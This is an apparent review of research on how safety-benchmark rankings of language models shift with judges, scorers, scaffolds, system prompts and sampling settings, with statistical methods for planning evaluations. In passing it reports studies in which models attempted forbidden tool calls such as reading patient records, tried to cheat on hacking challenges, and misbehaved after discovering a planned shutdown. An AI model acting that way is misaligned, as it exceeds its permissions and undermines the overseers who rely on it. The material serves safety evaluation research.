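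A harsher scorer doesn't necessarily change the order of the models. In rankings of the 13 models under each combination of benchmark and scorer, leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two of the three models with refusals removed were always among the four least safe. Rankings in the middle varied more. One finance model ranged over nine places, and another finance model and a medical one ranged over six each. Any of these benchmarks could therefore identify a model that had lost its refusals, but a bank choosing between two finance models could get different answers from different benchmarks.

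Agreement also depended on the type of harm. If two benchmarks' privacy tests measure the same thing, their rankings should match each other more closely than either matches its own benchmark's rankings for other harms. The table gives the average rank correlation for both comparisons.

| Type of harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
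| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Economic harm | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Physical harm | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Illegal activity | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Financial advice | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Only the first four types pass, by margins of 0.03 or less. The high correlations partly reflect the choice of models, because a few models without refusals will score as unsafe on almost any benchmark. The bottom three rows are more informative. A model asked how someone could use surveillance cameras to obtain private information might explain the risk in general terms. Some scorers count that explanation as unsafe, while others count only step-by-step instructions. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched the categories by name, so two "privacy" sets may also contain rather different requests.

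### Rewording the judge's instructions

A judge model can change its verdict on the same response when an evaluator rewords its instructions. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected one response from each of six models to each of 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every response under 12 prompts, all with the same definition of harm. Half of the prompts told the judge to check a response claim by claim and half to assess it as a whole, and half of each group also gave it an expert persona. Each of these four combinations came in three wordings.

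Across 12 versions of the judge's prompt, the share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's ranged only from 3.2% to 5.2%. Most of this variation came from wording rather than from the two planned differences between the prompts. For an average model, the rate varied by up to 10.8 points between wordings of the same kind of prompt, compared with 13.4 points across all 12 prompts. The judge was harsher with one wording in all four combinations of the planned differences. In the persona prompts, that wording described the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist" instead of, for example, a "senior AI safety evaluator", though the wordings differed in other ways too.

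To see whether the prompts changed the ranking of models, Zhang used Kendall's τ (tau), which compares two rankings one pair of models at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly opposite ones and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Six models form 15 pairs, so if two rankings disagree about one pair, τ is (14 − 1)/15, or 0.87. The average τ between the judge prompts was 0.89, so two prompts disagreed on average about slightly less than one of the 15 pairs.

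An analysis of variance on the published rates gives a similar result. The tested model accounts for 71% of the variation, the judge prompt for 18%, and the interaction between them for 11%. A harsh judge prompt adds many points to a model with many borderline responses and few to a model that rarely gives one, so much of the interaction widens the gaps between models without changing their order.

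The reversals were mostly in the middle of the ranking. GLM-5's harmful rate ranged from 7.2 points above Claude Sonnet 4.6's to 1.8 points below it, depending on the prompt. When Zhang resampled the requests 1,000 times, the order of this pair changed with the prompt in 83.6% of the samples, and the order of Kimi K2.5 and Sonnet did in 67.9%. These percentages make the ranking look less stable than it is, because a sample counted even if only one of the 12 prompts reversed the order. With the actual requests, Kimi had a lower rate than Sonnet under 11 of the 12 prompts. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe under all 12. MiniMax M2 was usually the safest, but its order relative to GPT-4.1 changed with the prompt in about half of the samples.

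Copyright requests explain most of the sensitivity to the judge's wording. The rate of harmful responses to them varied by 39.6 points between judge prompts, compared with at most 5.4 points for any other category. They make up a quarter of the test, so they could account for about 10 of the 12 points of variation in the six models' average rate. The judge's wording would have mattered much less in a test of only weapons or cybercrime requests.

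### When differences between judges cancel out

As with scaffolds, switching to a stricter judge preserves the gap between two models only if it lowers both models' scores by the same amount. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes evidence that automated judges tend to give higher grades to models from their own family.

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of conversational quality in which five models rated one another's answers and their own from 1 to 10. Qwen 2.5 7B rated itself 8.02, level with Gemini 3 Flash at the top, but came last on the average of all five judges with 7.13. Adding questions doesn't correct this, because the judge has the same preferences on every question. A single judge picked a different top model from the full panel in 51% of repeated samples. Rotating the five judges across the answers, with the same total number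 of ratings, reduced this to 20%, though a panel doesn't remove a bias that all its members share. Single judges are not always this unreliable. On a second test, about mental health support, four of the five judges produced the same ranking.

Rerunning one judge doesn't show how much different judges disagree. On answers about German public services, *MÖVE* (2026) found that scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between reruns of the same judge. Disagreement can be severe in safety tests. Seven judges in *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) had a Fleiss' κ of about 0.23, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at spotting explicit harm, such as violence, than at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields, such as finance.

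A judge can also change the measured effect of a configuration. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026), four models answered medical questions, many with important information missing. One prompt was standard, and the other told the models to list the missing evidence and avoid a firm diagnosis if they lacked enough. When GPT-5.4 nano judged the answers, the second prompt cut the rate of overconfident answers by 24.7 points, from 49.3% to 24.7%. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same answers, the reduction was 13.1 points. The two reductions would have matched if one judge had only been stricter by a constant amount. Three doctors reviewed samples of the answers without knowing the judges' ratings. GPT-5.4 nano had flagged every answer that most of the doctors considered unsafe, but also 45% of those they considered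 safe. The second prompt did make the models more cautious, but the measured size of the improvement depends heavily on the judge.

### Two decompositions that seem to disagree

Messing found that disagreement between judges accounted for about 44% of the variance on AILuminate, a benchmark of hazardous requests, more than any other source. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) found in *When No Benchmark Exists* that the tested model was the largest source, with a partial η² of 0.52, compared with 0.25 for the judge.

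The two analyses divide up different things. Messing took 141 responses from four commercial models and had three judges rate each one under five prompts and three temperatures, with eight repeats. His analysis treats each response as an item and doesn't include the tested model as a factor, so if Grok 4.1 Fast gave more harmful responses than Claude Opus 4.5, the difference would count as variation between items. His 44% therefore describes the uncertainty in verdicts on a fixed set of responses, and can't show whether judges matter more than models. About 94% of the verdicts were "safe", so a few borderline responses produced most of the disagreement. This is also why extra judges helped so much in his cost comparison, while more prompts and repeats added little.

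Gautam and colleagues analysed scores for whole models. In their test, an auditor model talks with the tested model in each of eight Norwegian scenarios, and a judge then grades the transcripts. The grades are averaged into one score per run, from 0 to 100, so disagreements about single transcripts partly cancel out before the analysis. The tested models were three sizes of Qwen3.5, from 4 to 35 billion parameters, each in its ordinary version and a version with refusals removed. These models differ more from each other than four commercial models that nearly always respond safely, so the model factor can explain more of the variation.

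The partial η² values add up to more than one, but they also show how large the sums of squares are relative to one another. Dividing each by the total of all four gives these approximate shares:

| | All six models | Ordinary versions | Refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 38% | 50% | 60% |
| Auditor | 14% | 23% | 11% |
| Judge | 12% | 18% | 12% |
| Residual | 36% | 8% | 18% |

The tested model is still the largest source of variation when the analysis covers only ordinary or only refusal-free versions, so the difference between the two kinds is not the only reason for its lead. The residual is largest when both kinds are analysed together, probably because the analysis has no interaction terms. A stronger auditor lowers the scores of the ordinary versions but has little room to lower those of the refusal-free versions, which are already close to the bottom of the scale.

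The auditor's questions affect what the tested model does, so the auditor is part of the test rather than the scoring. Gautam and colleagues argue that when an evaluator compares two models, differences between competent judges largely cancel but differences between auditors do not. They did not measure how much the differences between judges cancel. Using GPT-5 as the auditor pushed the ordinary models' scores down into a narrow band, which removed most of the differences the test was supposed to measure. The smallest judge rated 44% of the serious failures as minor or as passes, compared with about 10% for the two largest local judges and 4% when GPT-5 judged the same transcripts a second time.

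## Do safety rankings of models hold when the configuration changes?

A change of configuration can shift every model's score and leave the ranking as it was. If each score is a sum of effects, the difference between models A and B in configuration *c*, leaving chance aside, is:

y(A, c) − y(B, c) = [α(A) − α(B)] + [γ(A, c) − γ(B, c)]

Subtracting one model's score from another's under the same configuration cancels the overall mean and the configuration effect, because both scores contain them. The result is the average gap between the models plus the difference between their interactions with the configuration, so the models can rank differently from their averages only because of an interaction.

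The three-by-three table of unsafe responses contains a reversal of this kind, although the interaction accounts for only 10% of the variance. Model A's average unsafe response rate is 6 points lower than model B's. In configuration 1, the interaction raises A's rate by 4 points and lowers B's by 4. This 8-point shift is larger than the 6-point gap between their averages, and it makes B the safest model in that configuration.

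The interaction's share can fall sharply without making the ranking more reliable. If the evaluator adds a model D with unsafe rates of 80%, 88% and 96%, the interaction's sum of squares stays at 64 but the total rises from 664 to 11,196, so the interaction's share falls to 0.6%. A and B still swap places in configuration 1. To judge whether a ranking will hold, an evaluator has to compare the interaction with the gap between the models being compared, both in percentage points.

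Some interactions between model and prompt can't reverse a ranking. For example, if a prompt multiplies every model's odds of refusal by the same amount, the models' refusal rates can change by different numbers of percentage points, but their order stays the same.

### How likely is a reversal?

Suppose that A is safer than B on average, and that in each configuration the interaction shifts each model's score by a separate random amount. These amounts follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Variances of independent amounts add up, so the difference between the two shifts has a variance of 2σ² and a standard deviation of √2 σ. The order reverses when that difference favours B by more than the average gap:

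chance of a reversal = Φ(−gap ÷ (√2 σ))

Φ gives the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. If σ is 4 points, √2 σ is 5.66 points, so a gap of 6 points is 1.06 standard deviations, and Φ(−1.06) is 14%. The table gives this chance, p, for three gaps, and two figures calculated from p.

| Average gap | Reversal in one random configuration (p) | Two random configurations disagree, 2p(1 − p) | At least one reversal in 48 configurations, 1 − (1 − p)⁴⁸ |
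|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 36% | 46% | over 99% |
| 6 points | 14% | 25% | over 99% |
| 12 points | 2% | 3% | 56% |

The third column applies when an evaluator tests the models in one configuration and an operator deploys them in another. The last column shows why a large grid will usually contain a reversal. With a 12-point gap, an operator who picks a configuration at random has only a 2% chance of getting one that favours the less safe model, but an evaluator who tries 48 unrelated configurations will probably find one. The last column also applies when somebody chooses a configuration to make a particular model look good.

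Models in the middle of a ranking usually have similar scores, so they swap places easily, while a model far ahead of or behind the others keeps its place. The same pattern appeared when Khan and Hadfield-Menell changed benchmarks and scorers, and when Zhang reworded the judge's instructions.

Variance components also give the chance that a configuration reverses the order of two models. If the models' average scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the interaction has standard deviation σ, the chance for a randomly chosen pair is arctan(σ/s)/π. This is 25% if s equals σ, 15% if s is twice σ, and 8% if s is four times σ. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's refusal experiment, the F value for the effect of model on the criterion was 395, and each model had 24 combinations of prompt family and clarity. The variance between models was therefore about (395 − 1)/24 = 16.4 times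 the residual variance, so s was about four times the residual's standard deviation. If the residual were all interaction, one of their prompts would put roughly 8% of pairs in a different order from their averages. Some of the residual is noise, so prompts alone would reverse fewer pairs. But their models ranged from very small to leading commercial ones, and an operator choosing between two similar models would face a higher risk of reversal.

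### Three small models in 48 configurations

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, counted ranking reversals directly. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, quantized to run on consumer hardware, on five benchmarks with about 295 items each. The benchmarks were TruthfulQA, BBQ, ToxiGen, XSTest and CrowS-Pairs, which uses pairs of sentences to test for social stereotypes.

They varied four things:

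- the prompt template: a bare question, a question with an assigned role, detailed instructions, or a request to reason step by step
- the number of worked examples in the prompt: none, three or five
- the sampling settings: greedy decoding, temperature 0.3 or temperature 0.7, with the two sampled settings averaged over five seeds
- the scoring method: software either extracted a label from the model's written answer or compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible answers

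Probability scoring doesn't involve sampling, so it adds only 12 configurations to the 36 with written answers, for a total of 48. CrowS-Pairs allows only probability scoring, so it uses only those 12. The whole grid has 3 × (4 × 48 + 12) = 612 cells.

For each pair of models, Li and colleagues counted the configurations in which the first model scored higher (N₊) and those in which it scored lower (N₋). They divided the smaller count by the total number of configurations, |C|:

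flip rate = min(N₊, N₋) ÷ |C|

A flip rate of zero means the order of the two models never reversed, and the maximum, 0.5, means each model led in half of the configurations. For each benchmark, the table shows the flip rate of the least stable pair and how many of the six possible orderings of the three models occurred in the grid.

| | All configurations | Written answers only | Probabilities only | Orderings reached |
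|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0 | 5 |
| BBQ | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 4 |
| ToxiGen | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 5 |
| XSTest | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.25 | | 0.25 | 3 |

On XSTest, an evaluator could produce any of the six possible rankings of the three models by choosing the settings. But every pair of models kept the same order in at least 70% of the configurations, so some rankings were rare, and one appeared only at a temperature of 0.7. On BBQ, only four rankings appeared, but one pair of models came out in each order about equally often. The number of possible rankings is therefore a poor guide to how likely two models are to switch places.

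Some reversals came from mixing scoring methods, which are part of the measurement protocol rather than the configuration. On TruthfulQA, Yi ranked last in all 12 configurations with probability scoring. It ranked first when the models wrote their answers to the bare question, with greedy decoding and no examples, and neighbouring models in that ranking were at least 15 points apart. Changing only the scoring method moved Qwen's TruthfulQA score by up to 47 points. On ToxiGen and XSTest, the flip rates for written answers alone were at least as high as for the whole grid, so mixed scoring doesn't explain the instability there.

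A better explanation for those two benchmarks is that the models had similar average scores. On the four benchmarks with 48 configurations, the three models' averages differed by only 3 to 9 points, while each model's own score varied by 32 to 55 points across configurations. These correspond to a small gap and a large σ in the reversal formula.

The flip rate also counts reversals caused by noise, and it gives a one-item lead in a configuration the same weight as a 15-point lead. Two equally good models with no interaction would each lead about half the time by chance, which would give a flip rate close to the maximum. By the same formula, if σ were zero and each score had an independent standard error of 4 points, a true 2-point gap would appear reversed in 36% of tests.

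Noise probably doesn't explain the whole result. Li and colleagues repeated the TruthfulQA test in four configurations, using three different samples that each contained 80% of the items. Scores typically changed by 1.5 points between samples, and the models' ranking in each configuration stayed the same apart from one exact tie. But the samples overlapped heavily, so they would understate how much scores change with new questions.

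A software fault can also look like an interaction between model and configuration. In an earlier run of the experiment, the code cut off the end of long prompts, sometimes including the question. Correcting this and seven other faults raised Yi's average score by 3.5 points and lowered Qwen's by 0.6 and Mistral's by 1.0. Individual scores changed by up to 51 points.

Li and colleagues also ran Qwen in three widely used evaluation packages with nominally identical settings. On TruthfulQA it scored 46.0% in EleutherAI's package, 61.7% in Stanford's HELM and 67.7% in Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute. On BBQ it scored 91.0% in HELM and 68.3% in Inspect. The packages compared probabilities for different things, such as whole answers or just the option letters, and they may have sampled different questions. A test of one model can't show whether rankings reverse, but if two developers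 publish scores from different packages, equally good models could appear about 22 points apart.

Results from three small quantized models are not enough to estimate how often rankings reverse among today's leading models. Quantization itself seems to have little effect on the ordering. When Li and colleagues repeated a small part of the grid at higher precision, the ordering matched in 17 of 18 comparisons, although one of Yi's scores fell by 21 points.

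A model's size may affect how much its safety scores vary with configuration, but the direction of the effect differed between two benchmarks. Across four configurations of XSTest, the scores of Qwen's 7-billion-parameter version varied by 35 points, and those of its 32-billion-parameter version by 7. On TruthfulQA, the smaller version's scores varied by 49 points and the larger version's by 63. The two sizes of Yi showed the same pattern. A narrower range doesn't guarantee a stable ranking, because the scores of larger models may also be closer together. The experiment didn't test the long system prompts and tools that operators add to deployed models.

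### Larger models under different system prompts

The tool-use test in *Mind the GAP* resembles deployment more closely. It put six models in scenarios designed to get them to do something forbidden, such as reading patient records. The safety-reinforcing prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised, and the tool-encouraging prompt told it to call the relevant tools before answering. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model attempted no forbidden tool call.

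| | Neutral | Safety-reinforcing | Tool-encouraging | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 | 83 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 | 40 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 | 40 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 | 36 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 | 33 |

Claude ranks first under every prompt, but the order of the other models changes almost completely. DeepSeek is last under the neutral and safety-reinforcing prompts and second under the tool-encouraging one. GPT-5.2 is 16 points safer than Grok under the safety-reinforcing prompt and 8 points less safe under the tool-encouraging one. Between those two prompts, 7 of the 15 pairs of models change order, and in 6 of those pairs the two models' 95% intervals don't overlap under either prompt. These reversals are unlikely to be noise from rerunning the same scenarios, although each figure comes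 from only 42 scenarios, run 18 times each.

In an analysis of variance on the table, the model accounts for 51% of the variation, the prompt for 33% and the interaction between them for 15%. The interaction's standard deviation is about 13 points, or 7 without DeepSeek. Claude's average is 43 points above the next model's, so even with a standard deviation of 13, the formula gives less than a 1% chance that the next model would overtake it in a random configuration. The other five models' averages are within about 7 points of one another, so the chance of a reversal is at least a third for every pair.

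DeepSeek's rise may reflect less tool use rather than better recognition of forbidden actions. It called no tools in 35% of runs under the tool-encouraging prompt, compared with 7% under the neutral prompt, and nobody has explained why. Claude called no tools in 74% of runs under the neutral prompt. Under that prompt, each of the six models was safe in only 11% to 24% of the runs in which it called at least one tool. Excluding runs without tool calls probably overcorrects, because in most of the scenarios any call to a data tool was forbidden and making no call was the right response. Still, an operator who needs an agent to use tools all day can't assume that Claude's lead would be as large in that job.

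For the protein-design requests in RefusalBench, switching from no system prompt to the restrictive one clearly reversed the order of one pair of models and may have reversed two others. Without a prompt, DeepSeek R1 refused 15.0% of requests and Nova Pro refused none. Under the restrictive prompt, Nova Pro refused 86.7% and R1 refused 31.1%. The intervals are far apart in both cases. Nova Pro also moved ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused 80.6% in both conditions, but their 95% intervals under the restrictive prompt overlap (80.9% to 90.9% for Nova Pro and 74.2% to 85.7% for Sonnet), so that order could be due to chance. Mistral Large 3 went from refusing none to refusing 35.6%, slightly more than R1, and that difference could also be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.7 refused the most requests under every prompt.

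However, ranking models by how often they refuse is different from ranking them by safety. In the main test, which used one neutral system prompt, Weidener and colleagues also subtracted each model's refusal rate for harmless requests from its refusal rate for the most dangerous ones. Grok 4.20 ranked first of 19 models on this measure but seventh on overall refusal rate.

Prompts that forbid a behaviour can change how models rank because some models follow them and others don't. In the hacking challenges of Kouremetis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 tried to cheat on 11 more challenges than Qwen3 Coder Next when given no instruction about cheating, but on four fewer under the severe prompt against it. A difference of four is about what chance can produce, so the evidence that the large gap disappeared is much stronger than the evidence that Opus became less prone to cheating than Qwen.

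### Changes that leave the ranking alone

Sampling settings seem to disrupt safety rankings much less than system prompts do. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) compared safety verdicts on the same requests under different generation settings. Each model's verdicts agreed only moderately across settings, with a Fleiss' κ between 0.48 and 0.76. But for eight of the models, the jailbreak success rate differed by less than 1.5 points between settings, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. The ranking of the models also held when the analysis included only their standard settings.

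Large differences between models can persist through much bigger changes in configuration. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 35 simulated office jobs, each with its own system prompt, tasks and tools. In each job, the model discovered a threat, such as a planned shutdown, and an opportunity to misbehave. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of misbehaviour was close to zero under all five types of threat, while Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rates. The prompt, threat and opportunity changed together from job to job, so the results don't isolate the effect of the system prompt.

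A ranking can stay the same even when all the test scenarios are new. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) used AI agents to write and run tests of whether a model favours itself when choosing between options. The tests ranked four Claude models in the same order as Anthropic's earlier evaluation, although the scores differed. A random ordering of four models would match 1 time in 24. The agents worked from example transcripts modelled on the earlier evaluation, so the two tests were more alike than independently designed tests would be. Raising the reasoning effort reduced Claude Sonnet 4's bias towards itself, which could change its rank if the other models respond differently to that setting.

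Rankings for one kind of behaviour may not hold for another, whatever the configuration. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared the rankings of 12 models across four agent benchmarks covering different risks and found almost no agreement (Kendall's W of 0.10, where 1 means identical rankings).

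## How many configurations must be tested, and what should be reported?

An evaluator can use a small pilot to work out how many configurations a reliable ranking needs before running the full test. The method comes from generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. Education researchers use it to separate differences between students from differences between the people who mark their work. AI evaluators can use it in the same way to separate differences between models from the effects of the test's configurations and items.

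### What counts as error

The calculation depends on what the evaluator wants to rank. A company choosing a system (one model in one scaffold) wants the measurement to include how well the model and scaffold fit together, but that fit counts as error for a regulator ranking the models themselves.

In a ranking, only effects that can change the order count as error. If all the models face the same configurations and items, these are the interactions that involve the model, together with chance. For a ranking of models, the generalizability coefficient is:

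coefficient = σ²M ÷ [σ²M + σ²MC/n_c + σ²MI/n_i + σ²e/(n_c × n_i)]

- σ²M is the variance between the models' average scores over all the configurations and items that the test is supposed to represent.
- σ²MC is the variance of the interaction between model and configuration. Testing n_c configurations divides it by n_c.
- σ²MI is the variance of the interaction between model and item, as when one model has trouble with requests that the others handle well. Testing n_i items divides it by n_i.
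- σ²e is the residual, which contains chance and any interaction between model, configuration and item. It shrinks with the total number of runs per model.

The coefficient equals the squared correlation between the measured scores and the models' true averages. If both follow a normal distribution, the chance that the test ranks two randomly chosen models in the wrong order is arccos(√coefficient)/π. That chance is 25% for a coefficient of 0.5, 15% for 0.8 (a common minimum) and 10% for 0.9.

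The formula leaves out the configuration's main effect, so scores can change in another configuration even when the coefficient is high. Whether a model meets a rule such as "no more than 5% unsafe responses" also depends on that effect. On every benchmark that Hardy and colleagues checked, absolute scores were less reliable than rankings. Bulut cites a study of agent benchmarks by Ndzomga (2026) in which changing the scaffold preserved rankings but not absolute scores.

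### A worked projection

Suppose a pilot gives σ²M = 36, σ²MC = 16, σ²MI = 900 and σ²e = 1,600. The models' true averages then have a standard deviation of 6 points, and the interaction with configuration has one of 4 points. With one configuration and 300 items, the coefficient is:

36 ÷ (36 + 16/1 + 900/300 + 1,600/300) = 36 ÷ 60.3 = 0.60

The table repeats the calculation for other designs. Its last column gives the minimum detectable difference, which is 1.96 × √(2 × error variance). If two models were equally safe, error alone would produce a gap larger than this only 5% of the time.

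| Configurations | Items | Runs per model | Coefficient | Pairs in the wrong order | Minimum detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 0.60 | 22% | 13.7 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.68 | 19% | 11.4 |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.69 | 19% | 11.1 |
| 4 | 300 | 1,200 | 0.81 | 14% | 8.0 |

With one configuration, the coefficient cannot exceed 36/(36 + 16) = 0.69 however many items are used, because adding items does not average out the interaction between model and configuration. Testing four configurations on 300 items each exceeds that limit with 1,200 runs, less than half as many as testing one configuration on 3,000 items.

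An evaluator limited to 300 runs per model could test 75 items in each of four configurations. Using the same 75 items every time would raise the coefficient only from 0.60 to 0.63, because having fewer items nearly cancels the gain from more configurations. Using a different set of 75 in each configuration would raise it to 0.74. Every model would still get the same items in each configuration, so the comparison between models would be fair. But the evaluator could no longer tell a difficult configuration from a difficult set of items.

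Four configurations are enough for a coefficient of 0.8 in this example, but not in general. Reaching 0.9 would take 22 configurations with 300 items, or six with 1,000. Similar models are harder to rank. If the standard deviation between models were 3 points instead of 6, four configurations with 300 items would give a coefficient of only 0.52, and adding configurations without adding items could not raise it above 0.75.

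The same 300 runs can be adequate for a narrower claim. If an operator will use exactly the tested configuration, the interaction with that configuration is part of what the operator wants to know. It therefore counts as signal instead of error, and the coefficient becomes (36 + 16)/60.3 = 0.86.

These figures concern average safety. Finding a model's worst configurations requires testing more configurations. Four chosen at random have a 34% chance of including at least one from the most dangerous tenth, and raising that chance to 90% requires 22.

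The projection is only as accurate as the pilot's variance components, which are very uncertain when the pilot has few models or configurations. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) recommends reporting the minimum detectable difference because it doesn't contain σ²M, the component that depends most on the number of models. An evaluator can also simulate data from the fitted statistical model and check whether the analysis recovers the right values, as Bulut did.

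### Why more tasks don't fix an agent leaderboard

In October 2026, Hardy and colleagues applied generalizability theory to 30,859 test runs from 22 agent benchmarks. Nine of these make up the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of results on web browsing, programming, science and customer service. On those nine, the coefficient ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking systems, but from 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the underlying models. A coefficient of 0.94 means that about 8% of pairs are ranked in the wrong order. At 0.15, 37% are, compared with 50% for random guessing.

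Adding more tasks of the same kind would hardly help. Even with unlimited tasks, the coefficient for models would rise by at most 0.10, and only two of the nine benchmarks could exceed 0.75. The coefficient for Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test that already has 300 tasks, would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

To measure how far two scaffolds agree about the order of the models, Hardy and colleagues define inter-scaffold reliability. It is the expected correlation between the models' scores in two randomly chosen scaffolds on the same tasks:

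inter-scaffold reliability = (σ²M + σ²MI/n_i) ÷ (σ²M + σ²MI/n_i + σ²MC + σ²e/n_i)

C stands for the scaffold. The numerator includes the interaction between model and item because a model that happens to suit the chosen tasks will do well on them in both scaffolds. In the worked example, with 300 items, the result is 39/60.3 = 0.65.

The estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. If scores follow a normal distribution, switching from one scaffold to another would reverse the order of roughly 45% of pairs of models on Online-Mind2Web and 18% on CORE-Bench Hard. But six of the nine benchmarks have only two scaffolds and the other three have three, so the intervals are wide, running from 0.004 to 0.58 for Online-Mind2Web and from 0.63 to 0.95 for CORE-Bench Hard.

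The number of configurations needed also depends on which scaffolds are compared. Most of the nine benchmarks pair a general scaffold with one built for that benchmark. The two scaffolds in such a pair probably differ more from each other than the three mature coding scaffolds among which Liu and Han found so little difference. An evaluator who expects operators to use mature products could therefore need to test fewer configurations than these results imply.

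Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, rather than adding tasks to one, raised the projected coefficient for models from about 0.44 to 0.75. The full set of tests cost more than $47,000, but Hardy and colleagues estimate that about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a coefficient of 0.71 for $8,144. Their adjusted estimates of model ability also agreed better with rankings from four other agent benchmarks than a simple average of scores did (average Kendall's τ of 0.79 versus 0.46), though three of these comparisons covered only six or seven models.

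Pooling may work less well for safety, because refusing dangerous requests, resisting flattery and avoiding bias are more loosely related than succeeding at different tasks. In Gringras's data, the interaction between model and benchmark accounted for about 59% of the random variation in cell scores. He projects that tripling the number of benchmarks to 12 and doubling the number of scaffolds to eight would raise the composite coefficient from 0.251 to only 0.51. Even then, an overall safety ranking would put about a quarter of model pairs in the wrong order.

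### Judges create the same ceiling

A single judge's preference for some models over others sets a ceiling in the same way. In September 2026, Anand measured this with 350,000 judgments of 42 systems, each a model with one of three prompt configurations. The ceiling for a single judge is σ²S/(σ²S + σ²SJ), where S stands for the system and J for the judge.

On MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks, the ceiling was 0.60 across all nine judges, which deliberately included a weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate. When Anand used only the six current judges, the ceiling was 0.798. To reach 0.8 with 30 items, an evaluator would need 25 judges like the original nine, or five like the six current ones. On the other three item sets, a single current judge could pass 0.8. The ceiling therefore depends on which judges an evaluator might plausibly use, just as the ceiling for configurations depends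 on which configurations operators might use.

Changing the scoring instructions helped more than adding items. Most of the study used a general 0-to-5 scale. MT-Bench's instructions, which use a 1-to-10 scale and include reference answers for some tasks, raised the ceiling from 0.62 to 0.80 on matched material. With these instructions, reaching a coefficient of 0.8 required 3 judges instead of 18.

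Asking which of two answers was better raised the ceiling to 0.986, though this test covered only 11 systems. It also introduced a new bias, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. That is larger than the median improvement of 7.0 points in 53 published comparisons of this kind, so evaluators need to show every pair in both orders. These benchmarks mostly measure answer quality, and the components could be quite different for safety.

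A technical fault nearly hid the chance variation. The service that passed requests to the judges had stored earlier responses, and at first it returned copies of them for 99.8% of the repeated judgments, which would have made the judges seem almost perfectly consistent. Evaluators who repeat runs should check that each response is new.

### A matrix of scores with the number needed to harm

Gringras proposes the Scaffold Safety Scorecard as an alternative to a composite score. Each row is a kind of safety, each column is a configuration, and each cell gives the percentage of safe responses. The scorecard also records whether the evaluator preregistered the test, hid the configuration from the judge, checked the judge against another judge, and tried other reasonable analyses.

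For each configuration, the scorecard adds the number needed to harm (NNH), a measure from medicine:

NNH = 1 ÷ |safe rate in the scaffold − safe rate without it|

Map-reduce's average loss of 7.3 points gives a number needed to harm (NNH) of 1/0.073, or about 14. This means about one extra unsafe response for every 14 items. Operators may find this easier to use than a difference in percentage points or an odds ratio.

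The NNH can mislead when the effect is small or positive. Llama 4 scored 0.9 points higher with map-reduce, but the formula ignores the sign and would give this improvement an NNH of 111. For ReAct, the average loss of 0.8 points has an interval from 0.2 to 1.2, so its NNH could be anywhere from 83 to 500. An NNH also applies only to the mix of requests in the test. An operator whose users never ask multiple-choice questions shouldn't expect one extra failure in every 14 requests.

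A matrix shows interactions that an average hides, but only for the configurations tested. Gringras therefore also recommends testing agents in at least one scaffold that splits the task into parts, checking how many safety instructions reach each part, and running safety benchmarks in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. He suggests reporting scores twice, once counting unreadable answers as unsafe and once excluding them.

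### Disclosure cards

A disclosure card records the settings behind a score. Li and colleagues propose one called GRID for safety benchmarks. The Harness Card from Zhang and colleagues is for agents and has seven parts:

- where the agent runs, and its limits on steps and time
- its tools and their error messages
- what it keeps in its context and memory
- how it plans, retries and stops
- what it logs
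- how it checks its work
- what it may do without human approval

Two such cards let a reader see whether two models ran under the same conditions, but not how much a difference in conditions changed the scores. Li and colleagues also point out that a developer can game a card by choosing favourable configurations. Each of the six XSTest rankings in their experiment could have been reported with an accurate card. An outside evaluator could prevent this by choosing the configurations, or drawing them at random, after the developer has submitted the model.

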